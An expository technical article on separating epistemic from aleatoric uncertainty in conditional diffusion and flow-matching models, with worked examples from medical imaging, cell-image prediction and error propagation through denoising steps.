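# Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in conditional diffusion models, and what they reveal about out-of-distribution generation

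## What a conditional diffusion model does and what it can be uncertain about

A conditional diffusion model is a neural network that turns random noise into an output, such as an image or a robot's next movements, by removing the noise in many small steps. An extra input, called the condition, specifies what to generate. It can be a class label, a text prompt, a scan or a camera view. Because each run starts from different noise, two runs on the same condition usually give different outputs. The outputs can also differ because the task itself allows several answers, which is called aleatoric uncertainty, or because the model has not learned the answer, which is called epistemic uncertainty.

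Medical imaging shows why the difference matters. A computed tomography (CT) scanner takes X-ray projections of a patient from many angles, and software rebuilds a cross-section from them. Fewer angles mean less radiation but a poorer measurement. In *Estimating Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty with a Single Model*, Chan, Molina and Metzler (2024) simulated noisy measurements from only 45 angles for 1,200 lung images. They used 1,000 of the images to train diffusion models to recover the original image, with a rough reconstruction from the 45 views as the condition. They then inserted metal implants, which they treated as foreign to the training data, along the spine in one image and reconstructed that image.

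Repeated runs give somewhat different chest images in both cases. With the ordinary scan, the likely reason is that more than one chest fits the 45 noisy views. With the implant, the model may never have learned how metal affects a measurement. More views would help with the ordinary scan, but a trained expert would need to check the reconstruction with the implant. Chan and colleagues have this kind of expert review in mind for medical imaging. A map of how much the samples differ is not enough by itself to distinguish the two cases.

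### From noise to an output

Training a diffusion model begins with corrupting the data. Take a clean example x_0 and mix it with Gaussian noise ε:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The index t counts noise levels from 1 to T, and ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t rises. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) showed in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* that models of this kind can produce high-quality images. They used T = 1000 and a noise variance β_t that rises evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02. The product of 1 − β_s over all levels s up to t gives ᾱ_t. With this schedule, the weight on the clean image is about 0.28 halfway through and about 0.006 at the end, so x_T is almost entirely noise.

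A network called the denoiser learns to undo the mixing. Each training step draws a clean example together with its condition c, a random level t and fresh noise ε, and adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the squared error

‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖²

where ε_θ is the network's estimate of the noise in x_t. Subtracting that estimate and rescaling gives an estimate of the clean image, so a prediction of the noise is also a prediction of the image. The squared error has a consequence worth keeping in mind: the best possible prediction is an average. If many clean images could lie behind the same noisy one, the ideal denoiser returns their mean, and at high noise that mean is a blur resembling none of them. A blurry estimate early in generation is therefore no sign of a badly trained network.

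The condition can enter the network in several ways. If it is an image, the simplest is to stack it onto the noisy image as an extra channel, as the conditional diffusion model in *NOIR* (2026) does at every step. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) passes the condition through its own encoder and feeds the result to the denoiser's inner layers by cross-attention, which suits text prompts. Cross-attention weights the parts of one input by their relevance to the parts of another. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) trains one network both with the condition and with an empty token in its place, then combines the two predictions during generation to strengthen the condition's influence. Stronger guidance makes the samples less varied, so the spread of outputs depends partly on a setting that the user picks and that is unrelated to ambiguity or gaps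 in training.

Generation runs from x_T back to x_0 and applies the denoiser at each level. With the condition added, one reverse step has the form that Gupta, Meyer and colleagues use in *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (2026):

x_{t−1} = a_t x_t − b_t ε_θ(x_t, t, c) + η_t

Here a_t = 1/√α_t, with α_t = 1 − β_t, and b_t = β_t / (√α_t · √(1 − ᾱ_t)). The last term, η_t, is fresh Gaussian noise with variance β_t (1 − ᾱ_{t−1})/(1 − ᾱ_t). Ho and colleagues got similar results with variance β_t, and they add no noise at the last step. On their schedule, the first reverse step subtracts about 0.02 times the predicted noise and adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of about 0.14. Early steps mostly replace old noise with new noise, and the image takes shape slowly.

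The only learned term in the formula is ε_θ, so the model's errors reach the output through it, either directly or because earlier errors have already shifted x_t. The randomness comes from the starting point x_T and the η_t, which together make up the sampler noise.

Sampler noise need not enter at every step. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, found that one trained denoiser supports a whole family of samplers:

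x_{t−1} = √ᾱ_{t−1} · x̂_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_{t−1} − σ_t²) · ε_θ(x_t, t, c) + σ_t z

In this formula, x̂_0 is the current estimate of the clean output, z is fresh Gaussian noise, and σ_t sets how much of that noise to add. One choice of σ_t gives the DDPM sampler of Ho and colleagues. Setting σ_t to zero at every step gives DDIM, in which the starting noise determines the entire path. The DDIM update closely resembles a numerical method for solving an ordinary differential equation (ODE), and ODE samplers are also random only at the start, as Jazbec, Wong-Toi and colleagues point out in *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (2025).

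Running DDIM twice from the same x_T and condition gives identical outputs, however little the model has learned about that condition, so matching outputs are not evidence of low uncertainty. But if an experimenter keeps x_T and the condition fixed and changes only the weights, any change in the output must come from the weights. To make the same comparison with DDPM, the experimenter also has to store the noise from every step and replay it.

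Flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, trains a network to predict a velocity that carries noise to data. In *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (Lipman, Havasi and colleagues, 2024), time runs from 0 at the noise to 1 at the data, the opposite of the diffusion convention. The simplest version joins a noise sample X_0 to a data sample X_1 by a straight line, X_t = t X_1 + (1 − t) X_0. Given a condition c, the network u_θ is trained to minimize ‖u_θ(X_t, t, c) − (X_1 − X_0)‖². Generation draws a noise sample and solves the ODE dx/dt = u_θ(x, t, c), so the initial sample is the only source of sampler noise. The ideal prediction is again an average, here over all the lines that pass through the same point. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes both families as learning a velocity field that transports noise to data, so most questions about uncertainty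 in one also arise in the other.

### Ambiguous tasks and unlearned answers

Aleatoric uncertainty is the variation that remains because several outputs fit the same condition. Two slightly different outlines of a blood vessel may produce the same 45 projections to within the noise. No number of additional training scans would be enough to determine which outline this patient has, though more projections might be. Aleatoric uncertainty is therefore irreducible only for a given way of measuring, a qualification that Chan and colleagues include in their definition but textbooks often omit. *Product-of-Gaussian-Mixture Diffusion Models for Joint Nonlinear MRI Reconstruction* (2026) gives an example from magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), in which the pixel-by-pixel variance across 100 reconstructions grows as the scanner takes fewer measurements, although the sampler only approximates the true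 distribution of images.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data or better training could reduce it. Two networks trained on the same scans from different random initial weights will tend to agree where training scans are plentiful, but they can differ much more on the implant, which neither has learned to handle.

Sampler noise is distinct from both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, though the literature does not always separate them. Gupta and colleagues use "aleatoric" for the noise η_t that a reverse step injects, which is narrower than ambiguity about the output. If a condition permits exactly one output, a good DDPM sampler injects noise hundreds of times and still reaches that output on every run, because later steps remove the noise that earlier steps added. A good DDIM sampler injects no noise after the start, but its runs still cover the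 whole range of outputs that an ambiguous condition allows. The sampler noise determines which output in the range a run produces, but the width of the range depends on the denoiser, which may make it too wide or too narrow.

The spread of one model's samples can include epistemic uncertainty that looks aleatoric. *Conditional Flow Models Convert Epistemic Uncertainty into Apparent Aleatoric Variance* (2026) reports that samples spread more widely than the true answers where the model has not fully learned how the output depends on the condition. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026), which concerns models that predict the energies of atomic structures, uses "aleatoric" and "epistemic" as working labels for two computed variances, without claiming that either variance identifies a unique source. It makes sense to read the caption "epistemic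 uncertainty" on any picture the same way.

### What can be out of distribution

"Out of distribution" means unlike the training data. In a diffusion model, the phrase can apply to the condition, an intermediate noisy state or the output, and papers do not always specify which one they mean.

The scan with the implant is an out-of-distribution condition. Kim and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *Towards Distribution-Shift Uncertainty Estimation for Inverse Problems with Generative Priors*, list everyday causes: a hospital acquires a new scanner, serves a different population or meets a rare disease. Even when the condition is ordinary, an intermediate state can differ from those seen in training, because the denoiser is trained on real images with the right amount of noise mixed in but during generation receives whatever the previous step produced. *IRSDE-Despeckle* (2026), a paper on cleaning up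 ultrasound images, describes how small errors accumulate in ambiguous or thinly covered regions until the path shifts towards plausible but incorrect anatomy. A finished sample is an invalid output if it breaks the rules of its domain or could not occur under the true distribution, like a malformed hand.

A strange condition probably often leads to strange states and then to a bad output, but there are clear exceptions. Kim and Fridovich-Keil trained a reconstruction network on handwritten zeros alone and applied it to simulated CT scans of all ten digits. (Their network is not a diffusion model, but it likewise supplies learned expectations about images.) It reconstructed the unfamiliar digits less well than the zeros, but still better than the standard reconstruction formula, which involves no learning. Bad outputs can also occur without an unfamiliar condition. Gupta and colleagues show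 a toy diffusion model of nine clusters of points on a square grid. The model has no condition at all, yet some of its samples land in the empty space between clusters.

Failure at the task is a separate problem. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) distinguishes visibly implausible artefacts from details that look plausible but have no support in the measurement. A clean image of a healthy lung is a valid output, but it is a serious error if the patient has a tumour. The CT benchmark *DM4CT* (2026) found a milder problem of this kind, in which diffusion models tend to recover fine detail that looks realistic but may differ from the true image. Inspecting the output alone would not reveal either error.

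A task can also fail because the condition contains too little information. *ReDiff* (2026), which synthesises high-field MRI images from scans by much weaker magnets, includes a case where all seven methods compared fail because the weak scan holds so little evidence. It advises flagging the case and not reporting the image. A detector of unfamiliar conditions would not necessarily flag this scan, since a poor scan can be of a familiar kind. An uncertainty score that detects unfamiliar conditions may therefore not detect invalid outputs or failed tasks, so each needs its own test.

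### When an estimate has the right size

An uncertainty estimate is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. When a method gives 90 per cent intervals for a large number of pixels, about 90 per cent of those intervals should contain the true value. Calibration is a stronger requirement than ranking, because a score may rank most bad reconstructions above most good ones without indicating how large the errors are.

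Miscalibration does the most harm where the uncertainty estimate is too low. *ReDiff* has an example with low predicted uncertainty and high actual error, which the score would not flag. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) gives a reason to expect such cases. A model can produce realistic samples from the wrong distribution, and the variance across them may then be low for an invented feature, making it look certain.

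Conformal prediction is a standard way to set a threshold with a guarantee for any score. One runs the model on held-out cases with known answers, scores each case (for example by its error divided by the predicted spread), and sorts the scores. With 99 cases and a target of 90 per cent, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. A new case from the same distribution then has at least a 90 per cent probability of scoring at or below the threshold. The guarantee does not extend to cases from a different distribution, and Kim and Fridovich-Keil observe that held-out cases from a new distribution are often unavailable when a system goes into use. A hospital with a new scanner may therefore have no guarantee when it most needs one.

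A threshold still needs a good score, and researchers have tried four main ways to get one that reflects what the model has not learned. They can train several models and measure how much the outputs disagree. They can keep one trained model, put a probability distribution on its weights, and measure how much the output changes as the weights vary. With less computation, they can leave the weights alone and examine how the model denoises, for instance the range of clean images it treats as compatible with a noisy one. Or they can change the training so that an unfamiliar condition produces a recognisable signal.

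## Splitting the uncertainty into two parts

However researchers obtain a set of plausible models, most of them split the uncertainty with the same formula. Suppose every model in the set generates outputs x for one condition c, and write θ for the weights of a single model. The law of total variance states that

Var(x | c) = E_θ[Var(x | c, θ)] + Var_θ(E[x | c, θ])

The aleatoric part, E_θ[Var(x | c, θ)], is the variance of each model's own outputs, averaged over the models. The epistemic part, Var_θ(E[x | c, θ]), is the variance of the mean output from model to model. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) credits Depeweg and colleagues (2018) with using the formula this way. Chan and colleagues apply it to finished diffusion outputs, which gives an aleatoric and an epistemic value for every pixel.

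Take two equally plausible models that generate a single number. One produces N(1,1), a Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 1, and the other produces N(3,1). Each model's own variance is 1, so the aleatoric part is 1. The means, 1 and 3, each lie a distance of 1 from their average, so the epistemic part is also 1. Pooling the outputs of both models gives a variance of 2, as the formula requires. (If the two models are only a sample from a larger set, the usual estimate divides by M − 1 instead of M, the number of models, and the epistemic part comes out as 2. Papers differ on this.)

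The formula counts all of each model's own spread as aleatoric, including any widening caused by model error, of the kind reported in *Conditional Flow Models Convert Epistemic Uncertainty into Apparent Aleatoric Variance*.

### Variance and information

The epistemic variance compares only the means. Suppose the two models produce N(0,1) and N(0,4) instead. Both means are 0, so the epistemic variance is zero and the formula attributes the whole variance of 2.5 to ambiguity. Yet the two distributions differ a good deal: the narrow one gives a value more than 3 away from zero about 0.3 per cent of the time, while the wide one does so about 13 per cent of the time.

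Replacing variance with entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an output is, fixes this:

I(x; θ | c) = H[p(x | c)] − E_θ[H[p(x | c, θ)]]

Here p(x | c) is the average of the models' distributions. The formula subtracts the models' average entropy from the entropy of that average distribution. The difference is the mutual information between the output and the weights, or how much knowing which model generates the output would reduce uncertainty about it. It is zero only when all the models have the same distribution. For two equally plausible models, it is about 0.34 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) if their distributions are N(1,1) and N(3,1), and about 0.09 if they are N(0,1) and N(0,4). The maximum for two such models is ln 2, about 0.69, which occurs when their outputs do not overlap.

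Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris (2026) point out in *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* that two models can have the same mean and variance but different output distributions. The variance formula can't distinguish such models. For example, one model might place its outputs in two tight groups near −1 and +1, while the other spreads them in a single hump around 0. If −1 means passing an obstacle on the left and +1 means passing it on the right, the second model often drives into the obstacle.

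Mutual information is much harder to compute. A diffusion model produces samples but no ready formula for their density, and estimating entropy from samples works badly when an output has thousands of pixels. Guilhoto and colleagues avoid the problem by using networks that output mixtures of Gaussians. They subtract an upper bound on the models' average entropy from a lower bound on the entropy of the pooled distribution, which gives a lower bound on the mutual information.

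Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, approach it from above. The mutual information is at most the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of mismatch between two distributions, over all pairs of models. For flow matching along straight lines, they prove that the divergence between two models depends only on their velocities u¹ and u²:

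KL(p¹ ‖ p²) = ∫₀¹ t/(1 − t) · E‖u¹(x_t, t, c) − u²(x_t, t, c)‖² dt

The average runs over states x_t on paths generated by the first model. In practice, one generates a sample with that model and evaluates both networks on the same state at each step. This requires no density, but the result is exact only for ideal velocity fields, which trained networks approximate. The bound can be loose. For N(1,1) and N(3,1), the average over all pairs, including each model with itself, is 1.0, while the true value is 0.34. For N(0,1) and N(0,4), the average is 0.28 and the true value is 0.09. The bound ranks these two cases correctly, which may be enough for a warning score, but it has no upper limit and so cannot be used to estimate the amount of information.

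### What counts as aleatoric

Researchers agree more on the formula than on which quantities to apply it to. Gupta and colleagues apply it to one reverse step rather than to the finished output. Once x_t and the weights are fixed, only the fresh noise varies in a DDPM step, so their aleatoric part is the variance of that noise, β̃_t, for every pixel. Their epistemic part is the variation in the denoiser's prediction across plausible weights, multiplied by b_t². They then accumulate this epistemic part over the steps.

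Under this definition, the aleatoric part comes from the noise schedule, so it is the same for a detailed scan as for one with almost no information. Ambiguity, as Chan and colleagues use the term, depends on the measurement and would remain with a different sampler.

DDIM adds no noise at each step, so the step-by-step aleatoric part is always zero, even when the outputs vary. Suppose a condition allows two answers, −1 and +1, with equal probability. A well-trained model sends about half of the starting points to each answer, so its outputs have a variance of 1. The one-step formula misses this variance, which comes from the starting noise, because it treats x_t as given.

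Some samplers fall between DDIM and DDPM. In *Improved Probabilistic Regression Using Diffusion Models*, Kneissl, Bülte and colleagues (2025) write the standard deviation of the step noise as its DDPM value times a setting that runs from 0 for DDIM to 1 for DDPM. Lowering the setting from 1 to 0.5 cuts the step-noise variance to a quarter. This variance is therefore not the aleatoric uncertainty of, for example, a CT reconstruction, which a user could not reduce without taking more X-rays.

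Step noise is therefore a poor measure of ambiguity. Gupta and colleagues, however, want to keep it out of the epistemic estimate, which makes sense whatever the noise is called. Their full method also holds fixed the other randomness along the path. More surprisingly, they also want to hold fixed the randomness of training, such as optimization noise, whereas Chan and colleagues treat the different weights that result from random initialization as a source of epistemic uncertainty.

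Other papers divide the uncertainty differently. A standard denoiser predicts only the average noise in x_t, but Kneissl and colleagues train theirs to predict a whole distribution, from which they derive an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. They suggest that more data might remove this uncertainty. That seems wrong for the width of the noise distribution itself, because several clean images can produce the same noisy one, so even a perfect denoiser would have to predict a spread. *How Confident are Video Models?* (2025) splits the entropy of a generated video into the vagueness of the prompt, which it labels aleatoric, and the variation that remains once a hidden state has fixed the prompt's meaning, which it labels epistemic. Under that scheme, even a perfect model would have epistemic uncertainty if it generated different waves for the same well-specified beach.

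Defining aleatoric uncertainty by the true conditional distribution avoids these results. But nobody can observe that distribution directly, so any estimate of aleatoric uncertainty depends on how well the models have learned the distribution.

### Holding the sampler noise fixed

One run of a model computes x = g_θ(c, z), where θ is the weights, c is the conditioning input and z is all the sampler noise. Several methods keep z fixed and change only the weights. *EMoE* (Berry, Brando and colleagues, 2025) does this with text-to-image models that contain several expert subnetworks. It passes the same prompt and starting noise through each of four experts and measures how much the internal representations vary between them after one denoising step.

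They justify the fixed noise by applying the law of total variance the other way round:

Var(x | c) = E_z[Var_θ(x | c, z)] + Var_z(E_θ[x | c, z])

In this version, E_z[Var_θ(x | c, z)] is the variance between models at fixed noise, averaged over the noise. The rest of the total variance comes from changing the noise. If the noise differed between models, the measured variance would mix the two parts.

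The fixed-noise disagreement is not the same quantity as the epistemic variance Var_θ(E[x | c, θ]), although papers often use one name for both. It can be larger but never smaller. If the two toy models generate 1 + z and 3 + z, their outputs are 2 apart at any fixed z, which gives a variance of 1, the same as the epistemic variance. If they instead generate z and 2z, which are distributed as N(0,1) and N(0,4), the epistemic variance is zero because the means are equal, but the fixed-noise disagreement averages 0.25 because the outputs still differ at nearly every z.

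Comparing models at fixed noise can also exaggerate their disagreement. If z is standard normal noise, two generators that produce z and −z have the same distribution, yet their outputs at fixed noise have an average variance of 1. Diffusion models with a deterministic sampler are less prone to this extreme case because the ideal denoiser is an average that the data distribution fully determines. Two models that had learned the same distribution perfectly would therefore turn the same starting noise into the same output.

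Fixing the noise removes random variation from the comparison, but if the models are imperfect, the result still depends on aleatoric uncertainty. In the earlier example, where the condition has two answers, −1 and +1, one model might send every starting point above 0 to +1, while another puts the boundary at 0.1. The two models are almost interchangeable, and the variance of their means is only 0.0016. But about 4 per cent of starting points fall between the boundaries and give opposite answers, so the average fixed-noise disagreement is 0.04, about 25 times as large. For those starting points, a tiny difference in the weights looks like complete disagreement because the condition is ambiguous.

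### A score for the condition or for one sample

When the noise z is fixed, the disagreement applies to one generated sample. Jazbec and colleagues define their uncertainty this way, so each image generated from a prompt gets its own score. They draw z once, generate an image with the original weights, and then generate five more from the same z, each with different plausible weights. If those five differ in content from one another, the original image gets a high uncertainty score.

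A score for the condition has to average over the noise. Chan and colleagues average many samples from each model before comparing models. Römer and colleagues average their velocity differences over a batch of starting points. *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* (2026) scores a condition by the variance across the deterministic conditional expectations of three separately trained flow-matching models, which excludes sampling randomness. Berry and colleagues also present their score as one for the prompt, but they draw the starting noise only once per prompt, so the score partly reflects that draw.

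The appropriate score depends on the decision. A hospital deciding whether a reconstruction model can handle a scan with a metal implant needs a score for the condition. Someone who generates a hundred portraits from one prompt and wants to discard those with malformed hands needs a score for each sample, because a condition score would be the same for all of them. In the unconditional toy model of nine clusters, a condition score would be constant, so only a sample score could identify the stray points.

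Test results for one kind of score are also weak evidence about the other. A method may rank portraits from a familiar prompt well but be useless for recognizing an unfamiliar prompt, because every portrait from the unfamiliar prompt could be wrong in the same way.

### How ambiguity leaks into the epistemic estimate

Estimating the epistemic variance requires each model's mean output, and in practice researchers estimate that mean from a limited number of samples. Say there are M models and K samples from each. The natural estimate averages each model's K samples and takes the variance of the M averages. But an average of K random samples is itself random, with a variance equal to the model's own variance divided by K. If A is the true aleatoric variance and E the true epistemic variance, the estimate therefore comes out on average at

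E + A/K

With E = 0.04, A = 1.0 and K = 10, this is 0.14, or three and a half times the true epistemic variance. Drawing more samples from each model reduces the error slowly, but adding models does not, because the error does not depend on M. Chan and colleagues use 10 sets of weights and 100 samples from each, with no correction. For these values of A and E, the estimate would then be 0.05, which is still a quarter too high.

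The error can also put conditions in the wrong order. Suppose the models disagree more in a second condition than in the one above, but the answer is less ambiguous, with E = 0.10 and A = 0.1. At K = 10, the estimate is 0.14 for the first condition and 0.11 for the second, so the condition with lower epistemic uncertainty gets the higher estimate. Guilhoto and colleagues cite benchmarks in which the aleatoric and epistemic estimates of modern methods often have rank correlations above 0.94. This kind of leakage is one possible reason among others.

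In *Uncertainty-Aware Distribution-to-Distribution Flow Matching for Scientific Imaging*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive the error for a method they call Bayesian Stochastic Flow Matching. They write that the ideal remedy is to estimate A from the spread within each model and subtract A/K. In the example, subtracting 0.10 from 0.14 recovers 0.04.

Subtraction corrects the average but leaves the random error, which can be severe when there are few samples. If M and K are both 4 and the outputs are Gaussian, the uncorrected estimate averages 0.29. Subtracting the estimate of A/K lowers the average to 0.04, but the typical error is about 0.26, and the estimated variance is negative roughly half the time. Large M and K would fix this but require M × K complete generations for every condition, which Wu and colleagues consider prohibitive for images.

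Wu and colleagues therefore reduce this error at its source with antithetic sampling. For each run with sampler noise ε, they make a second run with −ε and average the two outputs. If the output is linear in the noise, the noise cancels exactly. For example, a model that generates 1 + ε gives 1 + ε and 1 − ε, which average to 1. In general, pairing changes the error from A/K to A(1 + ρ)/K, where ρ is the correlation between the outputs of a pair. With A = 1, K = 4 and ρ = −0.8, the error falls from 0.25 to 0.05. Pairing would double the error if the output depended only on the square of the noise, since both runs would give the same value. The pairs also distort the aleatoric estimate, so they treat it as a score for ranking and not as a true variance.

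### Bayesian Stochastic Flow Matching on images of cells

Wu and colleagues test the method on models that predict what cells will look like after a treatment. Flow matching starts from a microscope image of untreated cells instead of from noise, so an ordinary model gives only one prediction for each image and treatment. To represent the variety of real responses, they add noise during generation and a learned correction that keeps the overall distribution of images unchanged at each moment. To vary the weights, they leave dropout on during generation. Dropout switches off a random set of the network's units, which roughly approximates drawing new weights. Each prediction uses four weight draws and, for each draw, four samples in two antithetic pairs.

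The added noise improves the predictions in most tests. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the features of generated and real images, and lower is better. On compounds absent from training, the model with added noise has an FID of 33.3, compared with 103.7 for CellFlux, a flow-matching model without the noise. On new assay plates, the mildest change, the two models are about equal.

To test the uncertainty scores, Wu and colleagues select images from conditions unlike the training data where the prediction is clearly poor. They compare these with familiar cases where the prediction is clearly good. The table gives the AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random poor case above a random good one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. BBBC021 and JUMP are the two collections of cell images, and all four columns use dropout.

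| Change from training | Aleatoric, independent noise | Epistemic, independent noise | Aleatoric, paired noise | Epistemic, paired noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New compounds and image intensity (BBBC021) | 0.741 | 0.731 | 0.742 | 0.809 |
| New image intensity (BBBC021) | 0.720 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.785 |
| New cell line (JUMP) | 0.856 | 0.833 | 0.869 | 0.794 |
| New image intensity (JUMP) | 0.438 | 0.418 | 0.309 | 0.890 |

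With independent noise, the aleatoric and epistemic scores perform almost identically in every row. Leakage would produce this result, since at K = 4 a quarter of the aleatoric variance enters the epistemic estimate. With paired noise, their performance differs, most of all in the last row, where the epistemic score rises from slightly worse than guessing to 0.890. Pairing does not always help, and on the new cell line it lowers the epistemic score from 0.833 to 0.794.

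The task is harder without the filter for clear-cut cases. When Wu and colleagues test only whether an image comes from a changed setting, regardless of prediction quality, the paired epistemic score falls to between 0.695 and 0.829 on the same four changes. It is 0.535 on new assay plates, though the model predicts those so well that there is little to warn about.

Wu and colleagues treat low uncertainty as the warning sign in all these figures, because the models' predictions vary less on unfamiliar inputs in these experiments. They describe this as a collapse towards overconfident predictions and advise checking the direction of the score again in other settings. If a user made the usual assumption that high epistemic uncertainty is the warning sign, the 0.809 in the first row would become 0.191, the 0.890 in the last would become 0.110, and the user would trust most of the wrong images.

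Guilhoto and colleagues prove that the mutual information vanishes as training data grow, provided the model can represent the true distribution and its parameters converge to the correct values. For an unfamiliar input, they say only that it can remain large. Neither formula guarantees that models will disagree about a condition absent from their training data. Dropout versions of a single network seem especially likely to make the same mistake because they share most of their weights.

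## How errors and noise travel through the denoising steps

A diffusion model applies the same weights at every reverse step, so one wrong weight can disturb an output hundreds of times. Each disturbance changes the next step's input. Later steps may shrink, preserve or amplify the disturbance, and the epistemic uncertainty of the final output depends on which they do.

To follow an error, imagine running a DDPM sampler twice with the same condition and the same sampler noise, first with the trained weights θ and then with slightly different weights θ + δθ. Write e_t for the difference between the two runs at noise level t. One reverse step changes that difference to approximately

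e_{t−1} = (a_t I − b_t ∂ε/∂x) e_t − b_t (∂ε/∂θ) δθ

Here a_t and b_t are the coefficients of the reverse step, and I is the identity matrix. The Jacobians ∂ε/∂x and ∂ε/∂θ are matrices of the rates at which the denoiser's outputs change with its input state and its weights, respectively. The fresh noise η_t is the same in both runs, so it cancels. The formula is linear, so it holds only for small differences.

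The first term carries the existing state error forward. Since a_t is slightly above 1, it would make the error grow on its own. But the state error also changes the denoiser's prediction, and subtracting that prediction usually removes part of the error. The second term adds the new error that the weights cause at this step.

Sampler noise and weight errors add up differently. The sampler draws fresh noise at every step, so the noise from different steps tends to partly cancel. The weight error δθ stays the same for the whole run and may shift the sample in the same direction at every step. A thousand independent errors of equal size add up to about 32 times a single error (the square root of 1,000), while a thousand identical errors add up to 1,000 times a single error.

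### An example with an exact answer

Suppose the true output for some condition is a single number drawn from N(m, 1). A model has learned this distribution correctly except for its mean, which it estimates as m + δ. Across plausible models, δ has mean zero and variance τ². Each model generates samples from N(m + δ, 1), so the epistemic variance of the output should be τ².

In this example x_t has variance 1 at every noise level, and the ideal denoiser has a simple formula:

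ε(x_t, t) = √(1 − ᾱ_t) · (x_t − √ᾱ_t · m)

Its derivative with respect to x_t is √(1 − ᾱ_t). Putting this into the recursion gives a multiplier of a_t − b_t√(1 − ᾱ_t) = (1 − β_t)/√α_t, which is √α_t. Replacing m with m + δ adds β_t√ᾱ_{t−1} δ at each step, so

e_{t−1} = √α_t · e_t + β_t √ᾱ_{t−1} · δ

The steps after t multiply the new error by a further √ᾱ_{t−1}, so it reaches the output as ᾱ_{t−1}β_t δ. Because β_t = 1 − α_t, this equals (ᾱ_{t−1} − ᾱ_t)δ. When these terms are added up, everything between the first and the last cancels:

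e_0 = (1 − ᾱ_T) δ

With the 1,000-step schedule of Ho and colleagues, ᾱ_T is about 0.00004. The output's error is therefore almost exactly δ, and its epistemic variance is within 0.01 per cent of τ².

The largest contribution from any single step, at around t = 220, is only about 0.27 per cent of δ. Halfway through generation, one step adds sampler noise with a standard deviation of about 0.1, while the weights shift the state by only about 0.003δ. Over all the steps, these small shifts add up to δ, and the sampler noise ends up with a variance of about 1, as it should.

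Now suppose someone treats the weight error at each step as a new random draw. The variances then add instead of the errors, and the total is

τ² Σ (ᾱ_{t−1} β_t)² ≈ 0.002 τ²

This is about 500 times too small, and a 90 per cent interval for m based on it would contain the true value only about 6 per cent of the time. The same error arises in *BayesDiff* (Kou, Gan and colleagues, 2023), which in effect redraws the weights at each step when it propagates variance, whereas Jazbec and colleagues keep one draw for a whole run. In the example, the *BayesDiff* method would give a total variance of about 1 + 0.002τ², where the 1 comes from sampler noise.

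The final error in this example hardly depends on the sampler. With DDIM on the same schedule, it is about 0.99δ. For flow matching along straight lines, the error obeys de/dt = (∂u/∂x) e + (∂u/∂θ) δθ, where u is the learned velocity. The solution here is e = tδ, so the error grows steadily from 0 at the noise to δ at the data. *SOAR* (2026) warns that an early velocity error in a flow model shifts every later state, so the network makes its later predictions at the wrong states and the errors compound. This can happen, but in this example the later predictions keep the error from exceeding δ.

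### When later steps remove an error and when they enlarge it

The multiplier is √α_t because the output is Gaussian. In general, it depends on how many clean outputs could have produced the noisy state.

If the condition allows exactly one output, a well-trained denoiser always predicts that output. Each step then multiplies an error in the state by √α_t (1 − ᾱ_{t−1})/(1 − ᾱ_t), which falls to zero at the last step because ᾱ_0 = 1. The last step therefore removes every error in the state and leaves only the error in the final prediction.

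An error can grow when there are two possible answers, −1 and +1. If the state is exactly halfway between them when ᾱ_t is 0.8, one reverse step on the schedule above enlarges a small error in the state by nearly 5 per cent, and the following steps enlarge it further. Once the state has clearly moved towards one answer, later steps shrink the remaining error as if that were the only answer. A small early error can therefore change which answer the run produces without affecting the answer's quality.

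A theoretical result supports this. The usual bound on a diffusion model's error grows with the square root of the diffusion time because it compares the learned sampler's whole path with the ideal one, so an early difference counts in full even if later steps remove it. Giapitzakis, Moitra and colleagues (2026), in *Error accumulation in reverse diffusion with an imperfect score*, compare only the outputs. They assume that the data distribution satisfies a Poincaré inequality (roughly, that no nearly empty gap separates one part from another). For an accurate denoiser, the main error term then no longer grows with the diffusion time, but with the square root of the logarithm of a constant that is larger when the distribution has bottlenecks.

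Many ambiguous conditions have gaps between their answers. For a mixture of well-separated clusters, Giapitzakis and colleagues prove the better bound for any quantity whose average is the same in every cluster. This excludes the share of outputs that falls in each cluster. For example, a robot's model may produce good paths on both sides of an obstacle but still produce too many on the left. The theory also takes the denoiser's average error as given. That error might be small for familiar conditions but large for an unfamiliar one, which would make the bound little help.

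Adding noise during generation can correct errors. *On the Error-Correcting Effects of Stochasticity in Discrete Diffusion* (2026) studies models of discrete data, such as text, and bounds the error after each step by A times the previous error plus B times the network's new error. More randomness reduces the effect of past errors but amplifies the network's errors in later steps. The result is a bound, not an exact recursion, but it suggests that neither a random nor a deterministic sampler is always safer.

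### The recursion of Gupta and colleagues

Gupta and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty with one draw of the weights for the whole run and all sampler noise fixed, as in the derivation above. They approximate the plausible weights by a Gaussian with covariance Σ_θ. To avoid rerunning the sampler for many draws, they compute the covariance Σ_t of the state error step by step:

Σ_{t−1} = a_t² Σ_t + b_t² J_t Σ_θ J_tᵀ

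J_t is ∂ε/∂θ at step t. Unlike the full recursion, this one multiplies the old error by a_t alone, without the denoiser's response to the changed state, and drops the cross-covariance between the error already in the state and the new error from the weights. That term is necessary when a weight error persists across steps, because the errors from all the steps must be added before they are squared.

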